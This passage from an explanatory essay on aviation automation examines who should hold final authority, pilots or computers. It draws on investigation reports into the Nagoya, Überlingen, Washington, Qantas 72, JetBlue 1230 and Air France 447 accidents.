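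Airbus warned operators after these incidents and added a caution to the manual in 1991. In June 1993 it offered a software modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot pushed with 15 kg of force. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended", not "mandatory", and China Airlines decided to install it when its flight-control computers next needed repair. None went for repair in the ten months before the accident, so the Nagoya aircraft flew without the modification.

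The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim. This seems right, because the first officer was pushing when the autopilots engaged at about 1,000 feet. French authorities made the modification compulsory in August 1994, four months after the crash, and China Airlines had finished installing it by early September.

### The Japanese commission and France

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors without ranking them. They included the crew's actions, the missing warning, the unclear manual, and the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to make the modification compulsory. The commission recommended that the autopilot give way to a firm push at any height and in any phase of flight, and that Airbus consider ways to prevent or signal extreme trim. It also asked for better training at China Airlines, but warned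 that routine training could only partly prepare crews for an emergency. The design should therefore account for how people think under stress.

France, where Airbus designed the aircraft, objected to parts of the draft report. In comments printed with the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's final report, the French investigators argued that every pilot learns to disconnect an autopilot that does something unexpected, and that the pilots could also have held the trim wheel, as the Helsinki crew had done. The Finnish and German inquiries into the two later incidents had found operational causes, and neither had called for a change to the autopilot. The French also said that the first officer had practised this misuse of the autopilot in a simulator in 1992. The Japanese investigators confirmed that his instructor had ticked the item, but could not establish what the exercise had involved.

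The advice to disconnect is sound, but it works best before the trim has built up. The first officer did disconnect the autopilots, but the aircraft still tended to climb. The manual was little help because it described overpowering the autopilot as a safety device but also warned pilots against doing it. Four crews pushed against the autopilot in the same way in nine years, which suggests that this was a natural response and that the design should have allowed for it. The French investigators accepted this point, and had themselves recommended in June 1994 that overriding the autopilot should disconnect it.

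### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and the change in distance from one reply to the next gives the closing speed. If two aircraft are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, or 10 miles a minute, they will meet in about 36 seconds.

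When that time becomes short and the aircraft are too close in height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb, descend, or limit a climb or descent. The pilots of both aircraft at Überlingen had to carry out the command by hand.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio. Each estimates whether a climb or a descent would put more vertical distance between the aircraft, then sends its choice to the other, which has to choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, one of them changes according to a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses. When two aircraft are at the same height, as at Überlingen, it matters little which one climbs, provided that the other descends.

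The safety of the manoeuvre therefore depends on both crews. If, hypothetically, nine crews in ten obeyed their commands, independently of one another, at least one crew would fail to obey in 19% of encounters.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under Zurich air traffic control. The main account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

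| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Controller instructs crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS command to climb | TCAS command to descend |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | | TCAS command to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | | Crew report a TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS command to climb faster | |
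| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller had noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation. His instruction to descend reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the TCAS command. Five people were in the cockpit, and the BFU's chart of the last minute records their disagreement. A co-pilot in a rear seat said, "It says 'climb'". The pilot in the right-hand front seat replied, "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated his instruction, and the crew continued to descend.

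The Boeing's pilots began to descend within about two seconds of the TCAS command. Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew knew that TCAS had commanded the descent. The Boeing's crew reported it 23 seconds after the command, 13 seconds before the collision.

Both aircraft had descended 1,110 feet when they collided, so either could have avoided the collision by staying level. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed 1,110 feet below it, and the gap would have been greater if the Tupolev had climbed. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed 1,110 feet below it, roughly as the controller intended. Either TCAS's plan or the controller's could have worked, but the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

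### Unclear rules and one controller at night

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command as the immediate causes. It also found that the rules and instructions on TCAS from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to controllers' instructions and treated TCAS as an additional aid. A crew trained on that manual had reason to trust the controller, especially as he spoke first and sounded urgent.

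Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich centre, had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested. The controller on duty that night was working at two screens, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilots' website Code7700. His telephones were out of order, and he did not know that his warning systems were too. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the German report directed its widest criticism at Skyguide. The company accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

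These findings make it hard to blame Überlingen on the crew's disobedience alone. The German investigators, the BFU, nevertheless thought there could be only one procedure in future. According to an extract from their report posted on a pilots' forum, a crew must follow a TCAS command without delay and then report it to the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft.

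### The Japanese near-collision and later changes

A very similar conflict had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend when he meant a DC-10 at almost the same height. The 747's TCAS commanded a climb, but the captain followed the controller's instruction to descend. The DC-10's crew also descended, as their own TCAS had commanded. The aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, missed each other by little more than 100 metres after the 747's captain pushed the nose down sharply. About 100 people on the 747 were injured.

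In 2003, ICAO stated explicitly that a crew must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. A controller who knows about the manoeuvre must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

Engineers also changed the TCAS software. The version in use at Überlingen could reverse its commands during an encounter, but not reliably when both aircraft were climbing or descending at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 checks whether an aircraft is following its command and better detects when both aircraft's commands need to be reversed. At Überlingen, a reversal would have told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew would still have needed time to react, but the reversal's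 success would have depended much less on the Tupolev's crew changing their minds.

The rule still depends on pilots following it. In June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus A319 and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation reproduced by Squawk7777 (2013), a contributor to a pilots' forum, one crew had started to follow their TCAS command, then switched to the controller's instruction. The international rule had by then been in force for more than seven years.

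### Washington: no command near the ground

A rule that gives TCAS commands priority does not help when TCAS issues no command. On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. It warned the crew of traffic but gave no avoidance command, because TCAS is designed to inhibit such commands below about 1,000 feet and the aircraft collided at about 300. The limit is sensible because a command to descend could fly an aircraft into the ground, and frequent false alarms near busy airports would disrupt landings and teach crews to ignore the system. As with the reverser lock at Warsaw, a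 safeguard against some dangers left the aircraft exposed to a different one.

The jet's crew could do little with the traffic warning, because under FAA guidance adopted by their airline they were to look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre on the warning alone (NTSB, 2026). The controller never told them about the helicopter, whose crew were on a different frequency and believed they had the jet in sight. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system. The NTSB gave more weight to the airspace than to either crew, and its probable cause begins with the placement of a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path.

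A possible alternative to lowering the altitude limit is to fit the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system for helicopters that is still in development. In a simulation of the encounter, this reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than half without any change to the limits on the jet, according to the NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Helicopters routinely manoeuvre close to the ground, so the helicopter may be the better aircraft to receive the command. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation and assumes that the helicopter's crew would respond.

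### Who should have the last word?

Boeing has long held that the pilot is the final authority over the aircraft, whereas Airbus favours hard limits on what the pilot can command in its fly-by-wire aircraft. The Nagoya accident is a poor test of that difference, because the A300-600 had conventional pitch controls without such limits, and the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevator.

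A more relevant difference is how a pilot was supposed to take over from the autopilot. Airbus expected him to press the disconnect button, and the French investigators regarded the design, procedures and training as inseparable. The captain at Nagoya had previously flown Boeing 747s, and the commission thought that experience might have led him to expect he could override the autopilot by force. This was only one of its possible explanations, but the commission was concerned enough about differences between manufacturers to propose an effort to standardise such functions.

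The main argument for giving pilots final authority is that they may know something the designers did not foresee. At Nagoya, only the crew knew that they wanted to land and had selected go-around by mistake. A complete override would have given them back control before the trim built up. The argument against giving them final authority is that the crew's judgement was poor. They were high on the approach and confused about the mode, and the aircraft would probably have climbed away safely if they had released the column early and let the autopilot fly the go-around.

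That supports giving the autopilot final authority, but only when its mode and data are right. In the 737 MAX crashes, automatic trim worked against the pilots because of a false sensor reading, and letting it continue would have been fatal. Pilots need to be able to stop such a system completely, including its control of the trim. At Nagoya, the override covered the elevator but not the stabiliser, which was more dangerous than either full control or none.

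At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew already had final authority, and they chose to follow the controller. More authority would not have helped, because they did not know that the Boeing was descending too. The two TCAS computers had exchanged that information almost instantly. This is the best argument for giving a computer priority. When the safety of a manoeuvre depends on what another crew does at the same time, each crew needs to be able to predict the other's response, and individual judgement makes that harder. Some military aircraft go further and automatically fly an escape manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground.

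The two rules are therefore more compatible than they look. A pilot should be able to cancel an autopilot that controls only his own aircraft, and should normally obey a command that another crew is relying on him to follow. The exception for commands that would endanger the aircraft is still necessary, because a pilot can see things that TCAS does not detect. But it should be narrow, since a pilot who merely prefers the controller's plan may be making the same mistake as the Tupolev crew.

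The same division would make sense for machine-learned systems, but engineers would have to test how a learned controller responds when a person opposes its actions, including in situations that were rare or absent in its training data.

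## Flight-control computers acting on corrupted data: Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

The computers in the Nagoya and Überlingen accidents had correct data about their aircraft. On Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 over the Indian Ocean in October 2008, one of three air-data units sent false readings to the flight-control computers, which twice forced the nose down, injuring 119 of the 315 people on board. On JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320, the nose dropped for a few seconds in October 2025, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. Airbus's preliminary explanation is that solar radiation may have made a flight-control computer malfunction. Four weeks after the incident, regulators ordered airlines to modify or replace that computer on thousands of aircraft. Both aircraft types used hand-written flight-control logic.

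### Two minutes of warnings on Qantas 72

The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reconstructs the flight to the second. Each of the aircraft's three air-data units took readings from its own sensors and sent values such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack to the other systems. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began to mix brief false values, or spikes, into its output. The autopilot switched itself off two seconds later because the units' values did not match.

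Over the next two minutes, the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, which contradicted each other. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the other pilot's display and the standby instruments. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls.

At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The recorder measured a vertical acceleration of minus 0.8 g, compared with plus 1 g in level flight. Below zero, anything loose moves towards the ceiling, and at least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain could begin climbing back, and it lost another 400 feet in a second, milder drop at 12:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first drop, with twelve people seriously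 injured.

### How the computers chose between three readings

The fault was in unit 1, not in its angle-of-attack vane. The unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. Most of the recorded spikes were about 50.6 degrees, which is the result when a computer reads the number for an altitude of 37,000 feet as an angle of attack. The true angle was about 2 degrees. Unit 1 marked most of the false values as valid, so the flight-control computers could detect them only by comparing the three units.

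For most other data, the computers took the median of the three. Airbus avoided this for the angle of attack because of where the vanes were. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes could be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then come from the wrong pair. The computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, with three protections against a false reading:

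- They compared all three readings 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as reading 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and used that.
- In normal operation, they limited how fast the value could change, so a sudden jump had little effect.

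Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest an aircraft could fly on an old value while manoeuvring. When that time was up, the computers took the average of readings 1 and 2 at that instant. For this one calculation, they did not check the average against reading 3 or limit its rate of change.

This worked for the faults engineers usually expect. If a vane jammed, the computers would reject its unit after one second, while they were still using the held value. If unit 1 sent a single brief spike, it would end before the 1.2 seconds had passed. But a second spike could be in progress when the computers took their unchecked sample.

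### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

The flight recorder stored only one angle-of-attack value in every sixteen that the unit sent, so it could not show how long each spike lasted. Airbus tried different timings in an engineering simulator until the result matched the recorded movement of the elevators. The matching sequence for the first drop was as follows, with vane 3 also reading correctly throughout:

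| Seconds after first spike begins | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (unchecked average) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26, far above any normal angle for an A330. The second spike had begun before the holding period ended, so it did not start a new holding period. The limit on the rate of change was meant to slow a jump to a false value, but the computers had already accepted the false value, so the limit slowed the return to the true one. A spike that continued for 0.4 seconds after the sample produced a nose-down command lasting about 1.8 seconds.

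The computers would have ignored the second spike if it had ended at 1.1 seconds, and if it had begun at 1.3 seconds, they would have held the good value for another 1.2 seconds. The recorder captured more than 40 false angles during the flight, and others must have occurred between its samples, yet the aircraft pitched down only twice. The second pitch-down required at least four spikes and two holding periods.

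Two functions reacted to the false angle of 26 degrees. The stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down, and another function, which counters a tendency of swept-wing aircraft to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. Together they used two-thirds of the elevators' nose-down travel, which would have been reasonable if the angle had been real.

### What the pilots could do

The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second of the first drop, but his input had no effect until the command ended. During the second drop, the pilots had no control over pitch for about 2.8 seconds. Afterwards the aircraft responded normally and the captain recovered quickly. The ATSB's figures show the drawback of a firm limit. The captain could see that the aircraft was flying normally, but the computers overrode his input while they calculated that it was close to a stall.

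The crew could also have switched off unit 1's air data with a button on the overhead panel, but they had no indication that they should. The warning they saw concerned the other half of the unit, which measured the aircraft's attitude and position. The on-screen instruction was to switch the captain's displays to unit 3 for that information, but doing so did not stop the flight-control computers from using unit 1.

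Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews who saw this warning to switch off both halves of the unit, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. On flight 72, the recorder registered the attitude fault 1 minute 56 seconds before the first drop. A crew with this instruction would probably have had time to prevent both drops, provided the switches worked. Airbus revised the procedure twice over the next three months, first to cover cases where the "off" lights failed to come on, and then to have crews also turn off the whole unit with a rotary switch.

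The A330 also had three primary flight-control computers, but they all applied the same rule to the same readings, so the others could not outvote a false result. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. The channels sampled the data at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. This disagreement caused the first computer to hand control to another, but only about two seconds after the drop had begun. Similar faults during the second drop put the aircraft into backup control rules without stall protection for the rest of the flight.

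### How Airbus's safety assessment missed the gap

Airbus introduced the 1.2-second rule to fix a problem with an earlier algorithm. It had first reused the A320's algorithm, but on an A340 test flight in December 1991 the two right-hand vanes temporarily gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct reading from the left vane. Because the A330 and A340 shared most of their systems, Airbus redesigned the algorithm for both, then repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests on the new version.

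The analysts' assessment included the event that later happened, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. But they found only one possible cause, two air-data units sending similar false angles at once. They calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

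Part of the reason was that the supplier's list of ways the air-data unit could fail did not include repeated spikes that the unit marked as valid. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen only a few on any one flight. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the ATSB that a regulator would not generally look closely at a design change of this kind unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

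The software met its specification, but the specification had a gap. Because the rules were hand-written and readable, engineers who knew about the spikes could trace how two of them got through and then confirm it in a simulator. The readable rules had helped far less with predicting the failure. The algorithm had existed since the early 1990s, and neither the designers nor the safety analysts had noticed the problem.

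### How rare was the fault?

Airbus had rated an erroneous nose-down command as hazardous, one class below catastrophic. The ATSB agreed that a worse outcome was very unlikely. Near the ground, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected a spike that lasted more than one second. The other function was inactive at low speed or with the flaps down. When Airbus simulated the stall protection's command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

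The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only flight on which the gap had led to a nose-down command. The limit for a hazardous failure is one in 10 million hours, so the aircraft met the requirement. Airbus's own target was stricter, at one in a billion. If the true rate had been that low, the chance of seeing at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3%. One event is too few to estimate a rate well, but it suggests that the calculated probability was too low. This would be expected, because the analysis had left out the sequence that caused the accident.

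The fault in the air-data unit was also rare, with three cases known to the ATSB in 128 million hours of operation. The same unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006 without any pitch-down, and a different unit did the same on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. If all units were equally susceptible, it would be very unlikely for one to have the fault twice. The ATSB concluded that a few units probably had a slight hardware weakness that made them susceptible to some rare trigger.

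The ATSB could not identify what triggered the fault in the unit. Investigators considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including interference from a naval radio station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. They had too little evidence to confirm or rule out the remaining candidate, a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip. The unit worked normally after a restart, so investigators could not examine the fault while it was happening.

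### A few seconds on JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when the nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa without further trouble. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

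The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published a short notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, based on the first notification from the United States. According to the notice, the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds "before autopilot corrected", likely during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). The A320 has two ELACs, and each can take over from the other. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), JetBlue's maintenance record listed ELAC 2 as faulty, and the airline replaced it.

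If ELAC 2 issued a false command and the other computer then took over, redundancy ended the upset, though too late to prevent injuries. If the changeover itself caused the movement, a mechanism meant to protect the aircraft was partly responsible. Neither the notice nor the preliminary account establishes which happened.

### How a particle can change a number

Cosmic rays that hit the upper atmosphere produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. If a neutron hits an atom in a chip, it can release enough electric charge to change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It usually does no lasting damage, and the memory works normally once the computer writes a new value. The risk is much higher at cruising altitude than on the ground because there is less air above to absorb the particles. Some solar eruptions raise the risk further, but ordinary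 cosmic rays can cause upsets without one.

The effect depends on which bit changes. Suppose a computer stores an angle of 2.0 degrees in tenths of a degree, as 20, or 00010100 in binary. If the last bit flips, the number becomes 21 and the angle 2.1 degrees, which hardly matters. If the first bit flips, the number becomes 148 and the angle 14.8 degrees.

The simplest defence is an extra bit, called a parity bit, that makes the total number of 1s even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd, so the computer can detect the error but can't identify which bit to repair. An error-correcting code adds more check bits, each covering a different selection of positions. With *m* data bits and *r* check bits, the code has to distinguish *m* + *r* + 1 possibilities: no error, or an error in any one position. This requires 2^*r* ≥ *m* + *r* + 1. An eight-bit number needs four check bits, which give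 16 patterns for 13 possibilities. If two bits flip, this code can "correct" the wrong position, so designers often add another check bit to detect double errors.

Such codes protect stored data, but if a particle disturbs the processor during a calculation, the computer may store a wrong answer with valid check bits. Designers therefore also have two channels make the same calculation separately, or program the computer to reject results that are physically impossible for the aircraft. The A330's comparison of three sensor readings served a similar purpose, whatever the source of the error.

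### Why software can change the risk

A new software version can change what happens after a particle hits the chip, though not how often particles hit it. If a program recalculates a number 25 times a second, a flipped bit in that number lasts at most 0.04 seconds, which barely gives the elevators time to move, but if the program calculates the number once and uses it for an hour, the error can last up to an hour. A version that keeps an important value for longer, checks it less often or omits a plausibility check would therefore be more vulnerable on the same hardware.

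Press reports identified the affected ELAC software as version L104. The official accounts do not make clear which of these weaknesses, if any, that version had. The NTSB refers only to "a concern with ELAC software design", which Airbus had identified in a preliminary assessment of the A320's flight-control system.

Airbus found a weakness in the software, which engineers can examine by studying the code and injecting errors in a laboratory. It is much harder to prove that radiation triggered this weakness on 30 October because, as on Qantas 72, a flipped bit disappears when the computer restarts, unless the computer has logged it. Airbus said only that "intense solar radiation" may have caused the malfunction, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

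Outside engineers had even less information. In an online discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one contributor took the BEA's notice to mean that the autopilot had apparently stayed engaged throughout. That is a plausible inference from one sentence, but not a finding of the investigation.

The NTSB has not determined a cause, so the software weakness is only the leading explanation, with radiation as a possible trigger. Investigators had both ELACs examined at Thales, their French manufacturer, and sent other components to their makers for testing. They also brought in advisers from Northrop Grumman LITEF, another equipment supplier. The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, and the latest copy of that report, from August 2026, still lists the investigation as ongoing.

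### The order of 28 November

Regulators acted before they had proof. On 28 November 2025, Airbus sent operators an urgent notice, and EASA and the FAA made it compulsory the same day. About 6,000 aircraft were affected worldwide, according to press reports. The FAA's order covered about 545 of them, according to Flying, and most US airlines finished the required work by the deadline, although JetBlue initially had to ground more of its fleet.

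Airlines had to modify or replace the affected ELACs. According to AeroInside, they could make up to three flights without passengers to bring an aircraft to a place that could do the work. The directive also prohibited airlines from installing an affected computer again or converting an unaffected aircraft to the affected standard (AeroInside, *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*).

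This last provision helps explain the speed of the repair. Part of the fleet was already flying without the affected computers, so Airbus did not have to design and certify something new. Press reports described the repair on most aircraft as a return to the previous software version, which took a few hours. Going back meant losing any improvements in the newer version, but that matters little if the older one has a good record. The repairs were made within days, but the affected aircraft had already flown for another four weeks after the incident while Airbus looked for an explanation.

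### What redundancy caught and what it missed

The 737 MAX's MCAS function relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, but the A330 had two good readings out of three throughout the Qantas flight. Its computers rejected nearly all the spikes, and the autopilot disconnected almost at once, but a rule for combining the readings let two false angles through. A fourth sensor would not have helped if the computers still averaged the first two without checking them. On the JetBlue A320, the autopilot corrected the pitch within seconds, according to the BEA's notice. If Airbus is right about the cause, the bad data arose inside the computer, so extra sensors would not have helped there either.

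Redundancy could not undo what happened in the first second or two of either incident. At cruising speed, an unbelted passenger can be thrown against the ceiling in that time, so a backup that takes over quickly by flight-control standards may still be too slow to protect the people in the cabin.

Common software also spreads a design error to every aircraft that uses it. One correction can fix them all, but it has to be developed first. After Qantas 72, Airbus could not return to an earlier version of the A330 software, because every earlier version had the 1.2-second rule. The crew procedure came within eight days and became compulsory in November 2008, but Qantas's fleet did not have new software until November 2009. The new algorithm dropped the 1.2-second hold and checked for oscillating readings, so that the computers could reject a unit that kept producing spikes. EASA certified the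 new software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models during 2011, about three years after the accident.

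## Automation that hands control back: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the flight-control computers of Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, detected that their airspeed readings were unreliable and handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft within about a minute. It fell into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. The main account is BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Eight months before the accident, the computers of another A330, Qantas 72, had acted on false data and overridden the pilots. Flight 447's flight-control and warning logic was also hand-written, and it worked as designed.

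In a sudden handover like this one, automation does the routine work for hours, then disconnects when its data or rules are no longer adequate. A person who was only monitoring then has seconds to work out what has changed. Safety drivers in self-driving cars face the same problem.

### How ice took away the airspeed

An airliner works out its speed from Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three heated probes. Some high clouds contain so many ice crystals that the crystals collect inside a probe faster than the heater can clear them. The measured pressure then drops, usually for a minute or two, which lowers the indicated speed. In the BEA's worked example, an aircraft flying at 272 knots would show 97 knots. Its indicated altitude would also be about 300 feet too low, because the computers use the speed measurement to correct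 the altitude.

The flight-control computers normally used the median of the three speeds, which can be wrong if two probes ice up together. A separate check therefore looked for a drop of more than 30 knots within one second. At 2:10:05 UTC, that check switched the aircraft from its normal control rules to a backup set called alternate law. The autopilot disconnected at the same moment, and the autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) disconnected a few seconds later.

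Alternate law lacks the stall protection of normal law, the usual set of control rules, and relies on a stall warning instead. The sidestick also moves the roll control surfaces directly instead of commanding a rate of roll. In pitch, the aircraft still roughly holds its path if the pilot leaves the stick alone.

The autopilot's disconnection was a defensible response to unreliable airspeed readings, because the aircraft remained easy to fly. When investigators simulated the first minute after the disconnection without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

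### From 35,000 feet to the sea

The captain had left the cockpit for a rest at about 2:02. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He had 807 hours on the type, and his colleague in the left-hand seat had 4,479. It was night, and they were in cloud with light turbulence.

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved his sidestick from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled back, raising the nose from around 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that altitude only by losing speed.

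If we ignore thrust and drag, an aircraft that climbs a height *h* slows from *v*₁ to *v*₂, where *v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh*. An aircraft flying at 240 metres per second that climbs 900 metres, or about 3,000 feet, slows to 200. Lift at a given angle of attack depends on the square of the speed, so the wing would lose about 30% of its lift unless the angle increased. There was little room to increase it, because in cruise the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning.

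At 2:10:16 the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display became correct again, at 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb.

The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled back again. About fifteen seconds later, all three displayed speeds were valid and read 185 knots, so the original fault had cleared about a minute after it began. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. Automatic trim responded to the nose-up commands by moving the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed.

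The captain returned at 2:11:42. The aircraft was passing 35,000 feet again, descending at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In the last recorded data, it was falling at 108 knots and moving forward at 107, so its path was about 45 degrees below the horizon while its nose pointed 16 degrees above it.

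### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, and the stall warning could not sound without a valid reading. The rule made sense because the vane that measures angle of attack needs enough airflow to align itself, and an airliner moving that slowly is normally on the ground, where a stall warning would be false.

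In the stall, the air met the aircraft from so far below that the measured speeds fell under 60 knots. The system then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which stopped the stall warning although the aircraft was more deeply stalled than before. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds and stopped just as the captain came back to the cockpit. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the only way out of the stall, but it now seemed to cause the warning.

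The BEA thought the on-and-off stall warning had made it much harder for the captain to understand the situation, though by then it was probably too late to recover. A different rule could have kept the warning on until a valid reading showed a normal angle of attack. Every valid reading in the rest of the descent was above 35 degrees, so under that rule the warning would have stayed on until impact.

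The iced probes had already cut the stall warning short once. The warning's threshold rises when the aircraft's measured speed is low relative to the speed of sound. Shortly after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot's pull triggered two bursts of about a second or less. According to the investigators' reconstruction, the second burst should have lasted longer and a third should have followed. All three speed values were probably falsely low at that point, which raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and silenced the warning. The crew could therefore easily dismiss their first notice of an approaching stall as a glitch.

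### Guidance bars that came back by themselves

The flight director displays two green bars in the middle of each pilot's main screen. They show how to move the aircraft to follow the selected path, and when they form a centred cross, the aircraft is on it. The bars need valid data from at least two of the three air-data units. On flight 447, they disappeared when that data was lost, but the flight director stayed switched on. The bars reappeared as soon as two speeds agreed again, whereas a pilot would have had to press a button to re-engage the autopilot or autothrust.

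The flight director bars vanished at 2:10:08 and reappeared four times in the next forty seconds. At first they still guided the pilots toward the cruise altitude. When they came back at 2:10:26, they had changed mode and indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the aircraft's actual rate. From 2:10:47 they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute and stayed on screen for 53 seconds, during most of the continuous stall warning. For much of that time, a pilot following the bars would have had to raise the nose.

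A small label on the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the flight director bars, perhaps believing that they would hold the cruise altitude. The bars' return may also have made them more credible, because they disappear when their data are bad, so their reappearance suggests that the data are good again.

Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed tells pilots to switch the flight director off, which would have removed the false guidance that the fault caused. But pilots had to recognise the fault to know to use the procedure, and the crew never started it.

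### What the crew knew

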